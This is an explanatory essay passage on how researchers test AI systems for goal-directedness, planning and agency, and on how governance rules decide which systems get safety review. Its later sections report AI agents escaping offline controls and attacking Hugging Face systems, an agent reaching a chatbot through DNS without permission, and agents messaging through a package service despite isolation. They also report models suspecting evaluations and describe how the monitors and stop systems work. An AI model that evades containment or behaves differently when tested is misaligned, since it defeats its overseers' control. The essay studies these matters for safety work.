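A third task rewarded opening chests with keys, which were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the network collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys were useless. Such a preference is hard to see in advance because a system's MEG score alone doesn't distinguish ends from means. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a target only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as highly for the intermediate state as for the target. In their example, a system that is goal-directed towards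 what happens next week must also be goal-directed towards what happens tomorrow.

Whether the CoinRun network pursued any goal is a further question. Langosco and colleagues use Orseau and colleagues' test to define goal misgeneralization. The policy must earn little reward in the new situation, and its moves there must be more probable under the agent descriptions than under the device descriptions. Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities only for a simple grid world. For CoinRun, they relied on watching the network and further experiments, which favoured "move right" over "move towards the wall at the end".

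"Move right" sounds like a description of a device. In a later test, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. But this comparison counts only coins, not how often each one reached the end of the level, where the trained network's skill should show. It is therefore better evidence that the network ignored the coin than that it had a different goal.

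An observer who can design the levels can infer more about a system's goal. According to Arghal and colleagues, earlier work showed that such experiments can in principle identify the goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the system acts optimally and generalizes perfectly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives limits on how well an observer who can't intervene can predict an agent's behaviour in a new environment from its past behaviour. The paper assumes that a model of the world guides the agent. An agent whose model is slightly wrong may behave well everywhere anyone has observed it but differently elsewhere.

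### Training a classifier to spot goals

Another approach is to make policies that are goal-directed by construction and train a classifier to recognize them. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, generated policies in three ways. They chose some at random. They made others by assigning a random reward to every state or transition and finding an optimal or near-optimal policy. For the third group, the reward was sparse, meaning close to zero almost everywhere, so a policy had to look several steps ahead to earn it.

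The score for a policy is the ratio of its probabilities under two of these methods. Nobody can compute those probabilities for a large system, but a classifier trained on equal numbers of policies from each method can estimate the ratio. If it gives a policy an 80% chance of coming from the more goal-directed group, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

In 10,000 small random worlds with ten states and four actions each, the most useful clue to whether a policy was made for a reward was whether it stayed in the same state forever. Policies made for a reward were less likely to do this and tended to pass through states with more exits. Xu and Rivera connect this with theoretical work suggesting that optimal policies tend to keep more options available. The classifiers had more trouble telling policies made for sparse rewards from those made for dense ones.

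They then tested a simulated taxi that has to pick up and deliver a passenger. The classifiers learned to separate the groups of policies, but the results on other policies were inconclusive. When the researchers took trained taxi policies and randomly replaced some of the actions that kept the taxi in place, the classifier rated the damaged policies as more goal-directed than the originals. It had apparently learned to rely on a feature that usually accompanies goal-directedness, even where that feature was misleading, much as the CoinRun network had relied on the right-hand end.

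In the largest test, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. For some copies, the loss counted every token of an answer, and for others only one or ten random tokens. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity rather than their behaviour ranked models fine-tuned on a different set of problems in the expected order, with the one-token models rated most goal-directed. But all these models were learning to predict the next token. Counting fewer tokens gives a model less to learn from at each step, and the classifier may have detected that difference rather than goal-directedness.

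Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such classifiers can work, since different networks can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and found that a classifier given the raw weights could not identify which task a network had learned. This problem is harder than Xu and Rivera's, because Xu and Rivera's language models all started from the same parameters and their classifier used activity instead of weights. The failure is a good reason not to expect one classifier to work on unrelated networks, but it doesn't show that the networks contain no information about their goals.

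### Larger systems

MEG has so far been applied only to small problems. Computing it requires running many different policies in the system's environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a laptop and expect that the calculation may become intractable with many variables. They also note that two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and lead them to different parts of the environment.

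Work on language models has mostly replaced the question with an easier one. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities on a task it has been given. The researchers first measure the relevant abilities separately, then work out how well a model with those abilities could do. A score of 1 means that the model did as well as it could, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. Suppose that in their simulated world of blocks, random choices build a tower 20 centimetres high, the model's abilities would allow 50, and the model builds one of 35. It scores 0.5 because 35 is halfway between 20 and 50.

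This method avoids one fault of simpler tests. A model that measures blocks badly won't build the highest tower, but it can still score 1 if it does its best with the measurements it has. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the method could handle their cases of systems that lack the means to reach a goal. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

However, the method needs a known task, and people who worry about unintended goals don't know which task to test. A low score shows that a model didn't fully use its abilities on the task, but not whether it was pursuing another goal or none. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a network that aimed only for that end could score 1 for collecting coins.

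## Game-playing networks and language-model agents examined from inside

On CoinRun's training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a network that seeks the coin makes the same moves as one that seeks the right-hand end, and any difference between them must be internal. In a mechanistic test, researchers search the network's activations (the numbers each layer computes from an input) for parts such as a goal or a plan.

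*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. Unlike the definition by Hubinger and colleagues, this criterion doesn't require the network to represent an objective explicitly.

### Probes and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some fact from a network's activations. A linear probe has a separate set of weights for each possible answer. It scores each answer by multiplying each activation by the corresponding weight and adding up the results. The answer with the highest score is the probe's output. Suppose the activations are 0.5 and 2, the weights for "left" are 2 and 0, and the weights for "right" are 0 and 1. "Left" scores 1 and "right" scores 2, so the probe outputs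 "right".

An accurate probe can mislead in two ways. First, the probe may compute the answer itself from information about the input, which even an untrained network passes along. Researchers check for this by training the same kind of probe on the raw input or on a network with random parameters. Second, the activations may contain the fact even though nothing later in the network uses it.

Researchers test whether the network uses the information the probe detects by changing the activations and watching the behaviour. Adding the weights for "left" to the activations above gives 2.5 and 2, and the probe's output is now "left", with a score of 5 against 2. Arithmetic guarantees that change in the probe's output, so the experiment tests whether the network also goes left. Researchers can also set an activation to zero (ablation) or replace it with the activation from a slightly different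 input (activation patching).

### Plans in a Sokoban network

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues studied DRC, a type of recurrent network that other researchers introduced in 2019. It learned through model-free reinforcement learning, without a built-in planner or model of the game. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

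Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, which way the network would next push a box off it, if at all. Each probe received only the 32 activations for that square, yet it did far better than probes given the board itself. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and some changed course after running into an obstacle. When the researchers held the player still for five steps, the decoded routes predicted the network's later moves more accurately.

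The researchers then tried to change the network's plans. They built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and 200 in which one box had a short and a long route to a target. The network normally took the short one. Adding probe weights at a few squares made it walk the long path and still solve the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer. The same method worked for the long box routes in 56% to 81% of cases. Adding random weights of similar size worked in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels, so some of the effect may come simply from disturbing the short route.

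Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, ran similar tests on difficult standard levels. Their probe for box movements predicted at least 90% of moves 50 steps ahead. Using it to redirect a box worked 49% of the time, or 82.5% if they counted a success in any of the three other directions. The probe for the player's movements was only somewhat less accurate (72 against 86 on a standard 100-point scale), but using it to redirect the player worked just 7% of the time. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much the network relies on what the probe reads.

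Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the player sometimes walked in a small circle, usually near the start of a level, though every step lowered its score by 0.1 points. The network's plans improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing it to wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, the networks replaced many of the circling steps with waiting. The circles seem to give the network more time to compute. An observer who compared each move with the shortest solution would count the circles as mistakes, and so as evidence against goal-directedness.

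### Search or learned shortcuts

A plan doesn't have to come from a search. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the plan with the highest value. In 2024 they found no representation of each plan's value in the game-playing network they studied, and the benefit of extra thinking time didn't track how much work a standard search algorithm needed on the same level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search in this sense.

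Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the same network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and could read its plan directly from the activations, without a probe. The network keeps a set of grids, called channels, and a high value at one square of a "down" channel means that a box there will go down. Erasing what 59 such channels, called path channels, carried over from earlier steps lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

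The parameters connecting these channels show how a plan forms. Some start short path segments next to boxes and targets. Others extend a segment one square at a time in its current direction, or turn it. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can take over. Where two routes leave the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

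Extending a path one square in the direction of a push requires information about what a push does, so the network contains at least part of a model of the game. The path values also resemble estimates of how good each move is. On this basis, Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. They contrast the network with transformers that fit a regression to their prompt, which they don't consider agentic.

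There is now good evidence that the network does some kind of search. It develops alternatives, drops those that hit obstacles and settles on one, and it can do this on boards unlike those in its training. Strengthening its path-extending connections by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. A network that had only memorized responses to familiar positions would probably fail at this.

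It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective. Its training reward penalized every step, but the path values don't record how long a path is. The network usually takes the shorter route only because a short path connects to its target sooner. The researchers used this to make it choose the longer of two routes. So the preference for short routes comes from timing, and no part of the network represents it, much as Demski imagined a thermostat-like device with no part that represents its target temperature. The preference for targets is easier to locate. It lies in the connections that start paths at targets.

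Like the frozen chess program, the frozen network still fails the counterfactual test, because if a push began to move a box two squares instead of one, the network would keep extending paths by one square.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, combines a neural network with a conventional search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a 109-million-parameter transformer that treats each square as a token. It had learned to predict the results of searches by an earlier version, so looking ahead would have helped it during training.

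The researchers selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker network did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If the network works this out before playing the knight move, its activations for h4 should affect its choice of that move, even though the rook doesn't reach h4 until the third move. The researchers tested this by patching in activations from a slightly altered position. In the tenth layer, patching the square of the third move reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square of the first move, reduced the log odds by an average of 0.55.

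A single attention weight carries much of this information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. Setting that weight to zero had a larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 weights in the same attention pattern. Zeroing it lowered the log odds of the right move by over 1.5 in more than 10% of puzzles. A probe also identified the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same probe on a network with random parameters.

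These results are good evidence of look-ahead in difficult positions, but they cover only one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that the network does consider alternative sequences and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead depends heavily on the position.

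A network can also find the right move and then play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela's network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the winning move and the final layer did not. Nearly half of these led to checkmate. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described also operated in these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects.

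Most of the abandoned moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with quiet moves. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games. When they shifted the activations to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The training objective did not cause these errors, since the search that supplies the training targets put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move in the puzzles where the network had abandoned it.

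This makes it harder to classify a system by its internal parts. Someone who had found the look-ahead would have wrongly predicted checkmate, while someone who saw only the quiet move might have wrongly concluded that the network couldn't find the checkmate. A mechanistic test therefore has to establish whether a network contains a planning process and how often that process controls the output.

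### A language model in a grid world

Language models are harder to examine because they are larger and their training covers far more than one game. In February 2026, Arghal and colleagues reported a combined test of the behaviour and activations of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI language model. The model received a complete text map of a grid, reasoned in writing, and chose one step at a time towards a goal square.

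The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on grids 7 squares wide to 78.7% on grids 15 squares wide, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first and reached the goal.

But the model also moved towards a useless key. With the door removed, it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it collected the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The CoinRun network's tendency to go to the right-hand end also came from training. In that case researchers could see the cause in the training levels, whereas nobody can list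 everything about keys in a language model's training data.

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to predict what each square contained, using activations from just before the model began to reason. A small neural network did this with about 70% accuracy. On grids where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached only 39%. The decoded maps usually marked the true positions of the model and the goal, but also marked several neighbouring squares. The best single guess for either position was off by less than two squares on average.

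A blurred map could explain some of the model's mistakes. Averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the decoded one, so these may have been competent moves based on poor information. Chance would produce some of this agreement, though, because two of the four moves are often equally good on an open grid. The model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded one overall, by 86.9% to 82.5%. One would expect the reverse if the decoded map guided the model. The researchers suggest that this difference may arise because reducing each blurred position to a single square discards the model's uncertainty.

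The probes decoded the map with 75% accuracy before the model reasoned and 60% afterwards, while their accuracy on the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. Activations from before the reasoning were better for decoding sequences of five moves or more, but even with these the decoder got all five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would do so 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline because paths often continue in a straight line. One interpretation is that the model starts with a rough representation of the whole route and ends with little more than its next move.

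The causal evidence is much weaker than for Sokoban. Patching changed the model's choices only when the researchers patched every layer at once, and only at the grid tokens or the token just before the answer. Changing one layer at the places where the probes had decoded the map did not affect the choices. The map may be spread too widely for such a small change to matter, or the model may not use the information at those places. Until someone tests which explanation is right, the decoded map is evidence that the model represents the grid, but it does not establish how the model chooses.

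### A world model inferred from competence

There may be a way to establish that a system has a model of the world without opening it up. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that does well enough on enough goals must have learned one. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, its rules never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
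- The agent observes the full state, has at least two possible actions, and chooses without randomness.
- The agent takes a goal as an input. A goal is a chain of up to n steps, such as reaching one square and then another, or a choice between such chains.
- On every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate.

In the proof, an observer offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and notes which one it pursues. Suppose the mouse on ice could take instructions. The observer tells it to step right 20 times, always starting from the middle square, and to aim to land on the right either more than k times or at most k times. The mouse must show which goal it has chosen by its first move. If each step succeeds with probability 0.75, the chance of more than 14 successes is 62% and the chance of more than 15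 is 41%. A perfect mouse therefore picks "more than" when k is 14 and "at most" when k is 15. The observer can tell from this switch that a step succeeds about three quarters of the time, without having seen the ice or the inside of the mouse.

For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.75 and the agent handles chains of 101 steps, the error is at most 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.19 for one with a failure rate of 0.9. So even a fairly unsuccessful agent must have an accurate model if it can pursue long enough chains. Rare events are an exception, because when P is 0.001, the same perfect agent could be wrong by 0.004, which is several times P. An agent that is good only at goals it can reach with its next action need not have any model at all. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody could recover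 useful estimates from such an agent's choices.

The theorem is about what information a policy contains and doesn't establish how the policy uses it. An enormous table listing the best action for every history and goal would meet the theorem's assumptions, so an observer could extract a world model from it. But looking up an entry doesn't involve predicting anything or comparing plans, so the table would fail a test for search.

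The theorem also cannot identify a goal, because the observer supplies it. Richens and colleagues point out that planning derives a policy from a goal and a world model, while other methods infer the goal from the policy and a world model. They instead infer the world model from the policy and the goal.

Inferring an agent's world model from its performance is less certain when the agent performs poorly. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that if an agent falls short on some set of goals, it is possible to construct an incorrect world model that rationalizes its performance. The agent may have that false model, or it may have a correct one and choose badly. Probing the agent's activations, as Arghal and colleagues did, is one way to look for evidence of which explanation is right.

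### Whether inferring agency from behaviour is circular

Kagan and colleagues think an account of agency should not start from behaviour. Most accounts, they argue, define agency as a capacity for certain kinds of behaviour. If observers then infer agency from behaviour alone, the behaviour that was supposed to be evidence of agency becomes the criterion for it. Two systems that behave alike would count as equally agentic even if only one had the processes that make something an agent.

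They give the example of a poker player who makes the best decisions but loses because of bad cards. With other cards the same player would probably have won, so the result of one game is a poor measure of ability. They also cite work on agents that try to keep as many actions and states open as possible. Such agents can perform as well as agents that maximize reward, though something quite different drives them.

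The charge of circularity applies to people who believe agency is a hidden property but accept behaviour as sufficient proof of it. It applies less to Dennett, for whom being an agent largely consists in behaving in ways that the intentional stance predicts. One can reject that definition, but it isn't circular. In the poker example, watching many more hands would reveal the skill without looking inside the player, so the example supports varied tests and counterfactual experiments at least as much as mechanistic ones.

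Mechanistic tests also depend on behaviour. To identify which activations represented plans, Bush and colleagues labelled their training data according to where the network later pushed each box, and judged their interventions by whether its route changed. Examining a network's internals adds a way to distinguish processes that produce the same moves, such as a search and a table of answers.

Kagan and colleagues' condition for agency would also exclude some systems that plan. A frozen Sokoban network has internal states and fixed parameters, which seems to put it in their Class II and so rule it out as an agent. A system can compare future actions without being able to adapt its own rules, and vice versa.

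### Models that suspect a test

All these behavioural methods assume that a system behaves in a test as it would elsewhere. That assumption is safe for a Sokoban network, which cannot tell a test from any other situation, but much less safe for recent language models. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK government's AI Security Institute, 2 December 2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

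A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual. But the figure means that almost all of the evidence comes from cases where the model has considered the possibility. If a model behaved well in 1,000 test cases, only about 40 would show how it behaves when it hasn't. As with the two goals in CoinRun, "behave well" and "behave well when this might be a test" fit the other 960 cases equally, so they can't be told apart by a behavioural score.

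Langosco and colleagues could fix the problem in CoinRun by moving the coin. The equivalent here would be a test that the model doesn't detect, which gets harder to build as models get better at detecting tests. Developers can also monitor models in ordinary use, often by having another model read an agent's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the institute's post, that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

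Examining activations might help. A researcher could look for a representation of being tested and see whether removing it changes what the model does. But training a probe to find that representation requires many examples with and without it, and examples without it are now scarce. The probe might also learn whatever else distinguishes the remaining 4% of cases, just as Xu and Rivera's classifier learned to rely on whether a taxi stayed in place.

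## Which systems each test would send for safety review

Developers can't examine every optimizer closely, so they need a rule for choosing which ones to review. They could use any of the tests of agency as that rule and review whatever passes. The table shows each test's result for the seven cases and the assumption behind it. For many entries, no researcher has run the full test on the case, so the result comes from applying the test's definition.

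| Case | Behavioural test | Mechanistic test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-point regression | Formula and descent both pass, if the goal is low error and the data vary | Formula fails; descent passes if following a slope counts as search | Formula fails; descent passes if it takes the loss as an input |
| Reinforcement-learning run and its frozen policy, "always go right" | Policy passes if the cheese is usually on the right | Both fail, if comparing two counts isn't planning | Run passes and policy fails, if the policy is the side the learner settles on |
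| Actor-critic system, still learning | Passes for finding cheese, if the observer sees it adapt when the cheese moves | Passes if picking the highest predicted reward counts as search | Passes, as one agent or two depending on whether the model includes the critic |
| Predictor that changes its own data, inside an outer loop | Loop passes for low long-run error, if the observer knows how predictions change outcomes | Loop passes if comparing scores is enough, fails if it must predict its effects | Loop passes and refitting fails, if the model includes the effect on outcomes |
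| Transformer that fits a line to its prompt | Passes for low error, if prompts resemble those in training | Passes if a built-in loss counts as a represented objective | Fails, if nothing in the prompt can change the loss |
| CoinRun network | Passes for the coin and for the right-hand end, if the observer sees only training levels | Undecided until someone examines the network | Fails, if the network can't learn from its results |
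| Sokoban network and language-model agent | Both pass for their tasks, if they behave in tests as they do elsewhere | Sokoban network passes if connections that start paths at targets count as a goal; language model undecided | Sokoban network fails, if nobody retrains it; language model untested |

If passing one test were enough to require a safety review, something from every row would qualify. If three passes were required, then even on generous assumptions only the descent program that takes its loss as an input, the actor-critic system and the outer loop would qualify. The language model might also qualify, but its entries are incomplete. The three-pass rule would exclude the CoinRun and Sokoban networks, which act skilfully with fixed parameters.

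### Each test as a rule

The behavioural test would send too many systems for review, including even the formula for the best line. It would also miss any goal that the observer didn't think to score. A reviewer who scored the CoinRun network only on collecting coins in its training levels would find it strongly directed towards coins, and might approve it for that reason. The test also can't be applied until a system has acted, and a capable system's first actions may already do damage.

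A rule based on the mechanistic test would flag the Sokoban network for review, although it can only push boxes in a game. The rule would miss a huge table of good moves, which acts as well as a planner without planning. The "undecided" entry is a bigger problem, because the rule needs a default for systems that nobody can classify. These include nearly all large language models, so the default, rather than the test, would determine whether most of the important systems are reviewed.

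The counterfactual test's main advantage as a rule is that a designer can apply it before training anything. It would needlessly flag any curve-fitting program that accepts a loss. More seriously, it would miss most frozen policies, which are often what developers release.

### The process, the outer loop and the trained model

Reviewers can reduce these errors by specifying what they are reviewing. The full training process includes its data and any outer loop, and a reviewer who reads only the loss and the update rule can miss faults in those parts.

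In CoinRun, for example, the reward was correct but the training levels were flawed. In the prisoner's dilemma that Krueger and colleagues used, a reviewer would have had to examine the outer loop to explain why learners began to cooperate.

The trained model needs its own safety review even if the counterfactual test identifies the training process as the agent. The test determines which system would respond if its actions had different effects. It doesn't determine how the trained model behaves before the training process responds.

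The recommender that learned from long-run click records to show extreme articles fails the counterfactual test once it is frozen, but it keeps showing extreme articles and users' opinions keep shifting. Freezing even removes a safeguard, because a recommender that was still learning would switch to moderate articles if exposure stopped changing people's opinions, while the frozen one would not.

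If a training process passes the test for agency, that is a reason to examine the resulting policy more closely, because the test has identified an outcome the policy may have learned to bring about. The policy may have learned something else, though. For example, a policy trained to reach doors may have learned to seek red things instead. Some frozen networks can also adapt through their prompts, so a reviewer can't assume that fixed parameters mean fixed behaviour.

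### OpenAI's pauses

In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training because of what its models did before release. The first pause followed an internal cybersecurity evaluation in July, during which its models got around the controls meant to keep them offline and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that thousands of agents found a way out and hundreds took part in the attack. Evaluation normally leaves a model's parameters unchanged, so a rule that required review of training runs but not of frozen models would probably have missed this incident.

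OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and keeping its largest planned run on hold. It also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement-learning training and evaluation with tools for any model at least as capable as one called Sol. Classifiers inspect the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false.

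The second pause began after an incident on September 20. An agent working on a search task in training had no permission to use the internet, but it discovered it could send questions to a public chatbot through DNS, the service that translates web addresses into numerical ones. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026) states that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers.

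In November, OpenAI set out its new arrangements in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier models now train without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for ways out. A central system can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function.

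The document gives reasons for being strict at this stage. Models in research haven't finished their safety training, and they take huge numbers of actions that no one checks individually. Researchers may also run them at a larger scale than customers do, as when OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

This review targets the process, since it starts before the model is finished and can stop the run that is producing it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, also describes risks emerging during development.

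Containment limits what a model can do with a bad goal, but it doesn't reveal whether the model has one. OpenAI therefore requires another review of both the model and the safeguards before employees use a model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's messages and source code. The containment may still have gaps. Three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again.

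### What triggers duties in law

The European Union's AI Act uses two main categories, AI systems and general-purpose AI models. It defines an AI system by seven elements, and agency isn't one of them. The closest is autonomy, which the *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret loosely. A system that turns typed-in data into a recommendation has enough autonomy, as long as nobody specifies the exact output. The system doesn't have to learn after release. It must have objectives, but they may be implicit, and an observer may deduce them from its behaviour.

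The Commission's non-binding guidelines, first published in February 2025, exclude from the definition systems that improve or speed up established optimization methods, "such as linear or logistic regression methods", because these systems don't go beyond basic data processing. Long-established use is one indication that a system doesn't. The guidelines also exclude simple predictors, such as a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

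A simple predictor falls outside the definition if a basic statistical rule could perform as well, even if the predictor uses machine learning. The formula and gradient descent both return 1.6 for the two-point regression, so this criterion would classify them the same way. The counterfactual test can separate them because it depends on how each one reaches that number.

Another exclusion conflicts with the mechanistic test. The guidelines treat a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions by hand-written rules as a "classical heuristic", outside their definition of an AI system, though Demski considers such a program clearly agent-like. The guidelines also list search and optimization among the techniques that can make something an AI system, so the boundary is unclear.

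The Irish Council for Civil Liberties objected in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) that logistic regression does fall within the Act's definition. The objection has some force because logistic regression, even though it is an old method, learns from data how to make predictions, and a lender can use those predictions to refuse someone a loan. In the Commission's defence, the passage is mainly about systems that help with optimization, and the Commission insists in the guidelines on judging each system individually. It also points out that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act.

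General-purpose models come under a separate chapter. The Act imposes extra duties on models with "systemic risk", and Article 51 presumes that a model has the necessary capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate a model using other criteria in Annex XIII, including its number of users, the tools it can use and its level of autonomy. A property close to agency can therefore contribute to the decision, but it isn't required.

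California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations would meet the European presumption but not the Californian definition. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to *New York RAISE Act*, a November 2026 article in The Paypers. Neither law's coverage depends on whether a system is an agent. But SB 53 requires large developers to address catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control.

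These thresholds are easy to apply but only loosely related to danger. SB 53 is partly meant to gather evidence for better ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a law that lets companies design their own safety practices and lets government bodies check their claims. According to the paper, California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover.

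OpenAI uses both kinds of threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* adopts the legal definitions and applies mainly to released models. Its *Preparedness Framework* sets thresholds by capability. A model that reaches the "Critical" level in a dangerous ability needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. This would apply to a research model like the one mainly responsible for the July incident, if it reached that level.

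### The case for degrees of agency

Some researchers would give agency a larger role by treating it as a matter of degree. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic:

- Underspecification: the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- Directness of impact: its actions affect the world without a person stepping in between.
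- Goal-directedness: it acts as if it had been built to achieve a particular objective.
- Long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

"Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems" sets out criteria for agency to help anticipate harms. A system that scores highly on these criteria can make a series of linked mistakes before anyone notices the first. The paper also stresses that calling a system agentic doesn't relieve the people who build and run it of responsibility.

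*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* builds on this work. It warns that unless the term is redefined, policymakers may adopt obsolete or incomplete definitions, since companies and researchers already use it in incompatible ways. Once a system meets the paper's minimum requirements for an agent, a reviewer would grade it on five dimensions: how it interacts with its environment, how it learns, how autonomous it is, how complex its goals are, and how coherent its behaviour is over time. A factory robot with a fixed set of movements would rank lower on environmental interaction than a delivery robot that chooses actions to suit its surroundings. Bent's paper calls the result "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical associations of "agency".

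Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, turn the causal definition of Kenton and colleagues into a scale. They say a system has functional agency if it generates actions towards an objective, represents how actions lead to outcomes, and adapts when that relationship changes. A language model gets partial credit because it adjusts to its context without changing its parameters, though they think it represents only correlations between prompts and responses. A robotic gripper that revises its grasp after a failure ranks higher on both representation and adaptation. The scale partly fixes a weakness of the counterfactual column, where a frozen network gets no credit unless it passes outright.

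Miehling and colleagues also warn that developers underestimate risk when they assess models one at a time, because simple agents can achieve more together than any could alone. The July incident supports this warning. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but they used an internal service for software packages as a message board.

A graded scale avoids a yes-or-no verdict on borderline cases, but it has the same problems as the tests. Someone has to choose the system's boundary, the goal to measure and the weight of each dimension, and a developer who wants to avoid review has an incentive to choose whatever makes the system seem less like an agent. Using Bent's minimum requirements to decide which systems to review would be especially risky. A recommender that picks the next article by predicted clicks does no multi-step planning, so it isn't an agent by that definition,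 even if it changes the opinions of millions of people. Leaving it out does little harm to Bent's main aim, which is a clearer vocabulary for describing and comparing systems.

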